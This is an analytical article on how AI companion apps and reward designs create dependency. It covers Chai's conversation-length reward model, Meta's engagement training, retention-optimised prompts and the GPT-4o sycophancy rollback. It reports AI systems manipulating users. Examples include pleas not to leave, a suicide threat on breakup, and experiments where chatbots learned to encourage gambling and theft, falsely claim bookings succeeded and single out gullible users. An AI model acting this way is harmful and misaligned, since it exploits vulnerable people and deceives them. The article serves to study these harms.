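# Engineered Dependency in AI Systems: Reward Designs and Companion Products That Make Leaving Costly

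## What engineered dependency is

AI companions, of which Replika and Character.AI are two of the best known, are chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues looked at how such apps respond when a user leaves. They exchanged a few messages with each app, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now," and recorded the reply. One reply was: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

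The user can still close the app, but doing so now means leaving despite a plea for help that wasn't there a few seconds earlier.

Engineered dependency is dependence that a design produces or deepens because dependence keeps the other agent from leaving. The definition has three parts: an agent stays in a relationship, it would lose something by leaving, and a design choice explains that loss. The third part matters most, because leaving almost any good relationship means losing something. A patient who moves to another city loses a good dentist, but that doesn't show that the dentist engineered the patient's dependence.

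Exit cost is everything a user loses when the relationship ends. It has two parts, the lost benefit and separation damage, which leaves the user worse off than if they had never begun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lonely man would rate his days at 5 out of 10 before he had a companion app, 7 while he uses it, and 4 after the company shuts it down. His exit cost is 3 points, two for the lost benefit and one for separation damage.

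Deciding whether the design is to blame for that lost point takes a further comparison. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) judge harm against two imagined worlds, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. The first comparison identifies the damage from separation, and the second shows whether a different design would have avoided it. The design accounts for the lost point if the man would have ended at 5 with an app that prepared him for the ending. If every possible companion would have left him at 4, the cause is this kind of companionship rather than one company's choices.

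The dependent agent is usually a person, and most of the evidence concerns people. The definition would also cover an AI system that a developer trained to need its owner or the company that hosts it.

### Attachment

The psychology behind the plea comes from research on small children. The British child psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory from the 1950s onward. In *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development*, Ainsworth and Bowlby (1991) recall that their colleague James Robertson saw young children placed in institutions without their mothers go through distressed protest, then despair, and in longer separations a detachment that looked like indifference. Bowlby argued that crying, clinging and following belong to a system that evolved for protection and keeps working throughout life. Separation anxiety sets in when something activates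 that system and the attachment figure is not there to switch it off. He held that once the system is strongly active, only that particular figure can quiet it completely.

*Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment* (Ainsworth, 1969) describes dependency in the older psychological sense, in which a child seeks help, attention and approval, and it matters little who supplies them. An attached child, by contrast, is tied to one specific person, and the tie lasts through absence. Engineered dependency is broader than either. A person may be unable to leave a companion because no other would be the same one, or unable to leave a writing assistant even though any competent rival could replace it.

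Psychologists recognise attachment by four markers. The attached person tries to stay close to the attachment figure, physically or in thought (proximity maintenance), and becomes distressed when they lose or can't reach that figure (separation distress). They turn to the figure for comfort when in trouble (safe haven), and the figure gives them enough confidence to go off and do other things (secure base).

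The fourth marker is unusual because it is the ability to walk away. In *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), Ainsworth treats it as the criterion that distinguishes attachment from other affectionate bonds, but she then loosens it. Not all attachments are secure, so the person only has to seek a closeness that would make them feel secure if they found it. This matters for companion apps because someone can be thoroughly attached to something that never gives them the security they seek from it.

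A person can form this bond with someone who doesn't return it or with something that isn't human. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points to people's attachments to celebrities and objects, and argues that relationships with AI companions show all four markers, with the weakest evidence for the secure base. The attached party need not be human either. *The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs* notes that researchers have found the same behaviour in chickens, macaques and dogs. If an AI were the attached party, the markers would be weaker evidence of attachment, because a developer can train a system to produce the behaviour directly.

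None of this means attachment is a defect, and De Freitas thinks it can do people good. The tests for distinguishing a healthy bond from a manufactured one are a separate matter.

### Wanting, liking and what training rewards

People can also keep returning to something without enjoying it much. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge built a theory of drug addiction on the difference between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. They no longer sought food, but they still licked their lips when a sweet liquid reached their mouths. In addiction, by contrast, wanting grows while liking stays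 the same or declines.

The theory is about drugs, and a resemblance isn't enough to show that the same brain chemistry applies to chatbot use. But we can still safely ask whether a person enjoys these conversations and, separately, whether they feel driven to have them. Someone who feels driven to have them may not enjoy them.

The distinction matters because of how developers train these systems. A companion app runs on a language model, a program that generates text. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train such a model, the model produces a reply, some procedure gives the reply a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The word "reward" implies nothing about whether the model enjoys anything.

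Nobody can score millions of replies by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. It learns from people's judgments about which of two replies is better, or from traces of behaviour, such as whether the user wrote back. Developers can then use its predictions to train the chatbot. Alternatively, they can leave the chatbot as it is, have it draft several replies to each message, and send the user the one the reward model scores highest.

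Companies also track engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product in a session, measured in minutes or messages. Retention is whether they come back on later days. If 1,000 people install an app and 300 open it thirty days later, its thirty-day retention is 30%. Companies can simply monitor these figures, or they can train a system to increase them. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, as one that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement.

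A retention metric counts every returning user the same way, whatever their reason for coming back. One user may return because they enjoy the conversations, another because of an urge that enjoyment no longer explains, and a third because the companion seemed hurt last time. So if needy replies happen to keep people talking, a reward model trained on continued conversation will score those replies highly, and the chatbot will produce more of them, even if no engineer thought of using guilt to keep users.

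### Three routes to a costly exit

The emotional route, shown in the opening exchange, works through two feelings. A person who leaves gives up a source of comfort and may also feel that they are abandoning someone in need. De Freitas traces the second feeling to what attachment researchers call the caregiving system, the disposition to protect whoever appears distressed. He argues that a companion that simulates distress makes leaving harder for both reasons, and he calls the result "engineered caregiving dependencies."

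Much simpler machines have had this effect. The Tamagotchi, released in 1996, was an egg-shaped toy with a digital creature on its screen that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it was not alive and looked after it anyway. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) includes an archive recording in which the sociologist Sherry Turkle speaks of objects that "push on our evolutionary buttons."

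A companion can appeal for a user's care before the user tries to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a young man who told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that the remark made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he promptly asked what was worrying it. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who had come to think that the companion's existence depended on their conversations and wanted to know how to make sure it could go on alone. This user had no plans to leave, but the belief had already made leaving harder.

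Practical dependency doesn't require feelings. It arises when a person can't take memory, data and skills elsewhere, which is known as lock-in. A companion that has stored two years of conversation has a record of the user's family, job and private jokes that a rival product lacks. The provider, the company that runs the system, decides how much the companion remembers, what that costs per month and whether the user can export any of it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, argue that memory limits, subscriptions and corporate control turn emotional attachment into "technical and economic dependence." They recommend giving users control over memory, letting them take their data with them, and offering both technical and emotional help with leaving. Deletion is also difficult, because a person may want to keep the history but not want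 the company to have it.

Lost skills are easier to overlook. Someone who has let an assistant write every difficult letter for three years may find after cancelling that they write worse than they used to. This loss is separation damage in the strict sense, and moving the data to another service does not repair it.

The motivational route changes an agent's goals so that they require the other party. In people this comes close to wanting, in that the urge to open the app becomes an aim in itself, whatever the conversation is like. The route could be more literal for an AI. For example, a household assistant might be trained with rewards that it receives only when one registered owner approves of what it has done. If the training works as intended, the assistant ends up with aims it cannot meet anywhere else, and leaving that owner means failing at everything it pursues, whether or not it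 would also suffer. But the training may not work as intended, because rewarding a system for something does not guarantee that the system comes to pursue it.

In practice the routes overlap. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed said that her companion would bring up small details she had mentioned long before, and that this made her feel he cared. Those details are data she would lose by switching, and also part of the reason she would grieve.

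### Who gains, and who meant it

A business that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time looking at the screen. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that when a user says goodbye, a company whose app earns money from engagement learns that the user is about to leave and is tempted to act on it. An emotional appeal that keeps the user in the app longer brings in revenue immediately.

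Under a flat monthly subscription, by contrast, each extra message adds to the provider's computing costs but brings in no revenue, so the provider benefits from preventing cancellations rather than increasing use. If a constant share *c* of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscription lasts 1/*c* months. Cutting cancellations from 10% a month to 5% therefore doubles the average from ten months to twenty, and doubles the revenue per customer. Lock-in is profitable here because it discourages switching even in a month when the customer hardly uses the product. Guilt about abandoning a companion can have the same effect when the bill arrives. The motivational route suits both kinds of business, since a user who feels driven to return needs no discount or reminder.

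Many companion apps mix the two models, offering free messages up to a limit and charging beyond it. One participant told Chen and Hiniker that quarrels with her AI boyfriend quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to continue making up with him. People who notice the manipulation may leave for good, which limits how far a provider can go, but this risk mainly discourages crude tactics.

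A company can profit from a behaviour that no one there chose. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives as one of several possible causes, alongside training objectives and training data in which people already behave that way. Human writing contains many lovers who beg each other to stay, and a model trained on it can produce the same lines without being instructed to. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop where researchers sorted the causes of emotional reliance into "intentional" and "byproduct." They placed engagement maximisation near the boundary, since they could see it both as a commercial goal and as something that emerges when developers train a system to be helpful and coherent.

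One of the harshest cases that Chen and Hiniker report shows how hard it can be to identify what caused a companion's behaviour. When a young woman tried to break up with a user-generated character on Character.AI, it threatened suicide. The character was modelled on a figure from a novel who had a mental illness. The threat may have come from the character description, the underlying model, or training that favoured long conversations. Interviews and chat excerpts can establish what the companion wrote, but not which of these produced it. So when Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users," the word "designed" goes further than their evidence.

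Intent and foreseeable side effect therefore require different proof. Proving intent takes evidence of what people at the company were trying to do, such as an instruction to the model, a training objective, or a memo about departing users. For a foreseeable side effect, it is enough to show that the company kept a design when it could have known, from complaints or its own tests, that the design was making departure painful. Engineered dependency as defined here covers both. In the second case, the "because" in the definition refers to the selection process, in which the pleading stays in the product because it keeps people there, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

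## Chai's reward model for longer conversations

In March 2023 Chai Research, the company behind a chatbot app with millions of daily users, published an account of how it kept people talking. Users of the app chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) say they wanted chatbots "that prioritize user engagement to enhance retention." Their models are tiny by 2026 standards, but the paper remains the clearest published case of a reward built to retain users.

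### From user logs to the reply on the screen

The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Chai had trained it further on novels and other literature because training on ordinary conversations made its replies bland. A smaller reward model, built from OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, ran alongside the chatbot.

Chai trained its reward model on 50 million records of users' chats. Each record held a conversation up to one of the chatbot's replies, the number of messages the user sent afterward, and whether the user had asked for a different reply. Unlike paid rankings, these records cost nothing extra to collect, and more arrive every day.

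Chai used the reward model to pick the best of several drafts rather than to train the chatbot. This is called best-of-*N* selection, where *N* is the number of drafts. Chai mostly used four drafts. Going from four to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and going to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%, but extra drafts take more computing power and can slow the reply. When the researchers added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3% shorter.

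Choosing among replies the chatbot might have written anyway can make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot answers one farewell in twenty with a plea to stay, and that the reward model always prefers the plea. With four drafts to choose from, the chance that at least one is a plea is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With sixteen drafts, it is about 56%.

### What counted as a bad reply

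Chai's main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a conversation. A few very long conversations make this average unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's roughly 531,000 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. If nine conversations last ten messages and the tenth lasts 5,000, the average is 509. Irvine and colleagues therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is a reasonable statistical fix, but it excludes the heaviest use, which is where anyone worried about dependence would look first.

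The same records show a spike at 70 messages, the daily limit for free users. A longer conversation therefore brought them closer to having to pay or stop for the day.

To train the reward model, the researchers used conversation length to label each reply. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. In a conversation with *L* replies, reply number *i* gets a 1 if *L* − *i* ≥ *K* and a 0 otherwise, so the last *K* replies always get a 0. (The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups, but the explanation in words is clear.) The researchers tried *K* values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 worked best, though the paper still has the placeholder "X%" where the size of the improvement should be.

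For example, a nurse might chat with her companion one evening and receive ten replies. With *K* = 2, the first eight replies each get a 1 and the last two each get a 0. In the ninth, after she writes that she ought to sleep because her shift starts at six, the companion wishes her luck and tells her to rest. She thanks it and says goodnight, and in the tenth it says goodnight back. The training data therefore includes a kind and fitting farewell as a bad reply. The ninth reply would have scored a 1 if it had hinted at a secret that the companion was afraid to share and she had stayed for two more messages to hear it.

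Best-of-N selection depends only on the differences between drafts' scores, so it can still favor replies that discourage leaving, even if the reward model has learned that people who say goodnight usually leave whatever the reply. If "Sleep well" scores 0.05 and the hint of a secret scores 0.12, both scores are low, but the app still sends the hint.

People who talk for hours also count for more in the reward model's training data, because there is one record for each reply. With *K* = 2, a conversation of 500 replies supplies 498 successes and two failures, while the nurse's conversation supplies eight successes and two failures.

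Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what the winning replies said, so none of this proves that Chai's reward model favoured clinging replies. De Freitas and colleagues later recorded how Chai and other apps replied to farewells.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested its reward models through A/B tests, randomly assigning live users to different versions of its product and comparing their behavior. Most tests ran for about twelve hours. A reward model trained on 12 million records to predict whether the conversation would continue raised mean conversation length by about 51% over the same chatbot without one.

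Training the reward model on ten times as many records added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. A company that already has many users therefore has an advantage in learning how to keep them, because it can collect more training data.

The researchers measured retention in a separate thirty-day test. They divided new users into four groups, one with no reward model and three with reward models trained on different labels. The first model predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing the retry button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

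| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the baseline. If 10% of the group without a reward model had still been using the app on day 30, a 30.3% gain would put the group with one at about 13%. Chai nevertheless made retention the headline on its blog, describing the whole pipeline as "directly improving user retention by over 30%."

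In this test, the reward model that prolonged conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back a month later. The difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is larger than the reported margins of error, about 4.5 points on each figure. The advantage of combining the two labels is less certain, because the margins around 24.7% and 30.3% overlap.

The test shows that the choice of label affects retention, but not why. Retries fell by about the same amount in all three groups, by 8.7%, 7.9% and 8.2%, and the largest fall was in the group whose reward model was not trained on retries. These figures don't support the explanation that the retry label brought people back by teaching the system to avoid replies they disliked.

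It also can't show whether anyone became dependent. Irvine and colleagues did not measure users' wellbeing or their distress on leaving, or ask whether they were glad to have spent the extra time. Chai's logs would record that the lonely man from the earlier example opened the app on day 30, but not the two points he gained from his companion or the extra point he stood to lose.

### Do people return to what they enjoy?

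Irvine and colleagues' defence, which they state as an assumption, is that they want a chatbot so engrossing that the user "enjoys the experience and is thus encouraged to continue." This has some merit. People do abandon dull conversations, and few people would fault a novelist for making readers want another chapter. The retention test also gives the defence some support, since training on the label closest to a complaint brought back more people than training on the label that only counted messages.

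The labels treat continuing a conversation as a sign of enjoying it, which doesn't follow even if people who enjoy a conversation tend to continue it. As with retention, a user who writes back out of guilt or anger counts the same as one who is enjoying the conversation.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested almost exactly this label on BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. They trained several models on 3.1 million of its replies to pick the best of twenty drafts. One model predicted whether the user would reply at all, which is Chai's rule with *K* = 1. Another predicted whether the user would reply joyfully and in at least five words. Human judges then compared the chosen replies with those of the original chatbot.

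Selecting for any reply brought no improvement. Judges preferred the original by one percentage point, which is well within chance. The share of controversial replies from the chatbot rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering. When replies were selected for joy, judges preferred them to the original by 9.5 points, and the controversial share fell to 8.5%.

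The percentages all fall on whole or half points, which suggests a sample of about 200 replies per system. At that size, the rise in unfriendly replies could easily be chance, and the rise in controversial ones is of borderline statistical significance. BlenderBot also wasn't a companion that people had known for months. Still, the experiment is evidence against treating a user's next message as a safe proxy for enjoyment. The joy label also shows that a company can learn from users' behaviour without rewarding everything that gets them to reply.

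### What companies have trained for since

Chai went further within two months. Its website timeline says that in May 2023 it used reinforcement learning on the chatbot itself to "decrease the probability a chat session ends." Unlike best-of-N selection, which can only pick from replies the chatbot has already drafted, reinforcement learning changes what it drafts, so a once-rare plea for the user to stay can become its usual answer.

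Chai has continued to train its models for engagement. According to the same timeline, a new reinforcement learning method raised engagement by 15% in March 2025. That November, Chai began research on larger models "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime," and it reports that both rose by 25% when it deployed the models in December. In a press release, Chai credited its training methods with "longer Day-30 retention" and said that its users open the app more often than ChatGPT's do. On its current news page, Chai still describes its researchers' work as "optimizing for user retention" and reports further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. These are promotional claims without the test details that the 2023 paper gave, so they are good evidence of what Chai was aiming for but weaker evidence of how much the training achieved.

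Meta has published a much fuller account in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta aimed to increase both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters during a test week) and its depth (how much use came from those who used them at all). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

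The main reward in this system came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they found them. Meta also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label. The researchers used its scores to help select training examples, but decided against using them directly as a reward in reinforcement learning because a chatbot could too easily learn to exploit them.

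One problem they found with such signals was that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them a good night. Nie and colleagues worried that training on thumbs-ups would encourage flattery. A continuation signal carries the opposite risk, because it counts a farewell like the nurse's goodnight as a failure even when the user approves of it.

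Meta's researchers learned to distrust their reward model because it stopped predicting engagement. It rated their twelfth version above the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9% when the company released that version. The researchers then limited how strongly they optimized later versions for a high score. They also monitored safety violations, needless refusals, preachy replies and overused emojis, but they report no measure of loneliness, reliance or whether people wanted to use the characters less. A related project, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), trained a chatbot to attract "love" reactions and raised them by up to 28%, with the largest gains in emotional uses such as companionship and role-play.

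No companion company appears to have published a training target that measures its users' welfare. In a press release issued while Apple was reviewing its app, Chai (2026) said it wanted "to protect the long-term wellbeing" of its customers and the community. It described content moderation, attempts by staff to break the app's safeguards, and more human oversight. These steps may well prevent serious harm, but they don't measure wellbeing. The same release describes Chai as "designed to be the most engaging social AI."

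The most thoughtful defence of training for retention comes from a related product, Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents study Ash's conversations and propose changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its replies. Clinicians review each proposal, and the company tests the approved ones on users for about 48 hours. It rejects any version that does worse on safety or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what pleases them. Of the rest, it adopts the one with the highest next-day retention, provided that beats the current version's. Eight rounds raised retention by an estimated 13.2% after correcting for the luck involved in always picking the winner, and by 29.4% before the correction.

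Zhu and colleagues say they chose retention because surveys are a burden and many people drop out of them. They add that people who used Ash more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire, and that a chatbot can't help people who never come back. They admit that retention is a stand-in for the outcomes they care about, which "mature too slowly to optimize against."

This is a better argument than Chai's because it connects use to a measured benefit, but the connection is only a correlation. People who are already getting better may have more energy to keep using the app, and a prompt that brings more people back tomorrow won't necessarily make any of them less depressed. The safety checks can rule out a bad prompt, but the choice among the prompts that pass still depends on retention. If one of them worked by making users feel bad about missing a day, the clinicians would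 have to catch it, because it would look like a success in the retention figures.

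## Training on user approval and the GPT-4o update

People rate a reply as it seems when they read it, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by hiding a problem or by encouraging the habit that someone came to it to break. Asking users whether they liked a reply still looks safer than counting how long they stay, because a person who feels manipulated into another half hour of conversation can press the thumbs-down button.

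*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what large language models (LLMs) learned when trained to win high ratings from users. The researchers did not instruct the models to manipulate anyone.

### Training on simulated ratings

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users, because repeatedly releasing the chatbot to real people would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

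| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a habit they wanted to indulge, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the habit and leave out its costs |
| Booking | A booking that seemed to succeed, although the booking tool always failed | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Replies in conversations where they took a risk and it turned out well | Play down the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
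| Politics | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and a simulated user scored its replies from 1 to 10. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest scores counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the top ten and less likely to give replies like those in the bottom ten. The next round used the updated chatbot. This algorithm suits thumbs data because it learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need comparisons between two replies to the same message.

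Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because training could only reinforce replies the chatbot produced, and at the start it produced very few bad ones. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the process. By the end, when a simulated pharmacist wanted to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings," and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

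The researchers built these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do so. They admit that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for risky choices to reliably turn out well. The experiment does show that ordinary training will find such a weakness in the ratings if it exists.

### One user in fifty

Because most people with a gambling problem would not approve of a therapist encouraging it, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Some users were "gameable," meaning a harmful reply could win their approval, and the rest gave high ratings to sound advice. The chatbot saw notes about each user, and the notes on gameable users included traits suggesting they were gullible or "overdependent on the chatbot therapist." Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage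 their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Some algebra shows why being rare didn't protect gameable users. Suppose encouraging a gameable user raises the rating by *g* points and encouraging anyone else lowers it by *c* points. Let *p* be the probability that a given user is gameable, given what the chatbot can see. Encouragement raises the expected rating when *p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*. If *g* and *c* are equal, *p* has to exceed one half. A chatbot that can't tell its users apart has *p* = 0.02 for everyone, so encouragement lowers the expected rating. If a line in someone's notes raises *p* to 0.9, encouraging that person raises the expected rating, however few such people there are.

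The cue could be unrelated to gullibility. In one follow-up, where half the users were gameable, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

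In a real product, users who depend on the chatbot could easily be among those who rate it generously. If so, the most dependent users would get its worst advice. This is an inference, because the researchers built the trait into their experiment themselves. Their conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, and the reward did not depend on whether a user came back, so training gave the chatbots no incentive to keep users from leaving.

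### What the safeguards missed

Mixing standard safety examples into every round of training reduced the harm only a little in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

In the second approach, Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter let many such replies through, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors. In the therapy setting, the filter removed the blatant cases, but the chatbot still became harmful because it was trained on borderline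 conversations that had passed.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers ran a test for toxic language and two public tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to like it. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were gameable there was no difference. Safety training improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. Including that 2% of gameable users in a test would not help much, because a chatbot that failed with all of them would score only two points lower on average.

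A reviewer who searched the chatbot's reasoning for bad intentions would mostly have found kind ones. When the researchers had one of the trained models write out its reasons before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect what actually produces a reply.

### The update of April 2025

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. The model, since retired, was then the main one behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI listed "emotional over-reliance" among the risks.

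The rollout of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. After seeing how the update behaved, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check."

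The relative weight of the signals matters as much as what they measure, because changing the weights can favor flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If it makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

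OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, blames "too much" attention to short-term feedback. The longer account is more careful, calling its diagnosis an early assessment and saying that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It describes no experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal, which would be needed to separate that signal's effect from the others.

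The tests before launch missed the problem for two reasons. The offline tests, which OpenAI runs on prepared questions, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. In the A/B tests, real users liked the new version. But these tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are close to what the new signal rewarded, so they could not reveal whether training had gone too far in producing replies that people like.

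Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good metrics and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

Neither account suggests that OpenAI wanted people to depend on ChatGPT. Reliance was at least a foreseeable side effect, since staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and OpenAI released the flattering version because users approved of it. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the episode is too short to show that anyone came to depend on it.

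OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, try some models on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its earlier post had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in training.

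### From approval to reliance

Thumbs ratings can lead to dependency only if people prefer flattery and training on their approval produces more of it. Flattered users then have to come back more and turn to other people less, until they would lose something by leaving.

There is good evidence that users prefer sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, the preprint of the same title). People told they were right rated the replies 9% higher in quality than people told they were wrong. They were also 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less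 willing to repair the relationship. In related experiments with imagined quarrels, half of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who read a critical one.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, and they acknowledge that they had no neutral version. Some of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of a chatbot that tells them off.

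Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that training on approval produces flattery. For ChatGPT's flattery, such training remains OpenAI's best explanation. Flattery was common in deployed models. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested eleven of them on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. This doesn't show what caused the flattery, since models also learn from human writing and from paid raters.

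Evidence about return visits is weaker. In the live experiment, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They gave this rating after a single conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see who came back.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether flattery draws people away from friends and family. It reports five studies, the largest of which enrolled about 1,400 Americans for three weeks and divided them into four groups. Participants in three of the groups each held twelve conversations with a chatbot about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. One group used a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, another used a version that challenged them, and the third used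 a neutral version whose replies went through a second pass to remove any affirming language. The fourth group had no chatbot.

At the start, people generally preferred taking such matters to someone close to them over asking the chatbot. The gap between the two was 0.37 points narrower on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Both effects were small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

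Participants' satisfaction fell even though they did not see less of other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot changed how those people compared with the chatbot. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic one, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and felt less need to discuss it further.

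Ibrahim and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that flattery turned people against whoever they had quarrelled with, on another 1,099 people. A single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's side less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This is slightly at odds with the results of Cheng and colleagues. The questions were not identical, but the discrepancy suggests that part of the earlier effect came from comparing flattery with criticism.

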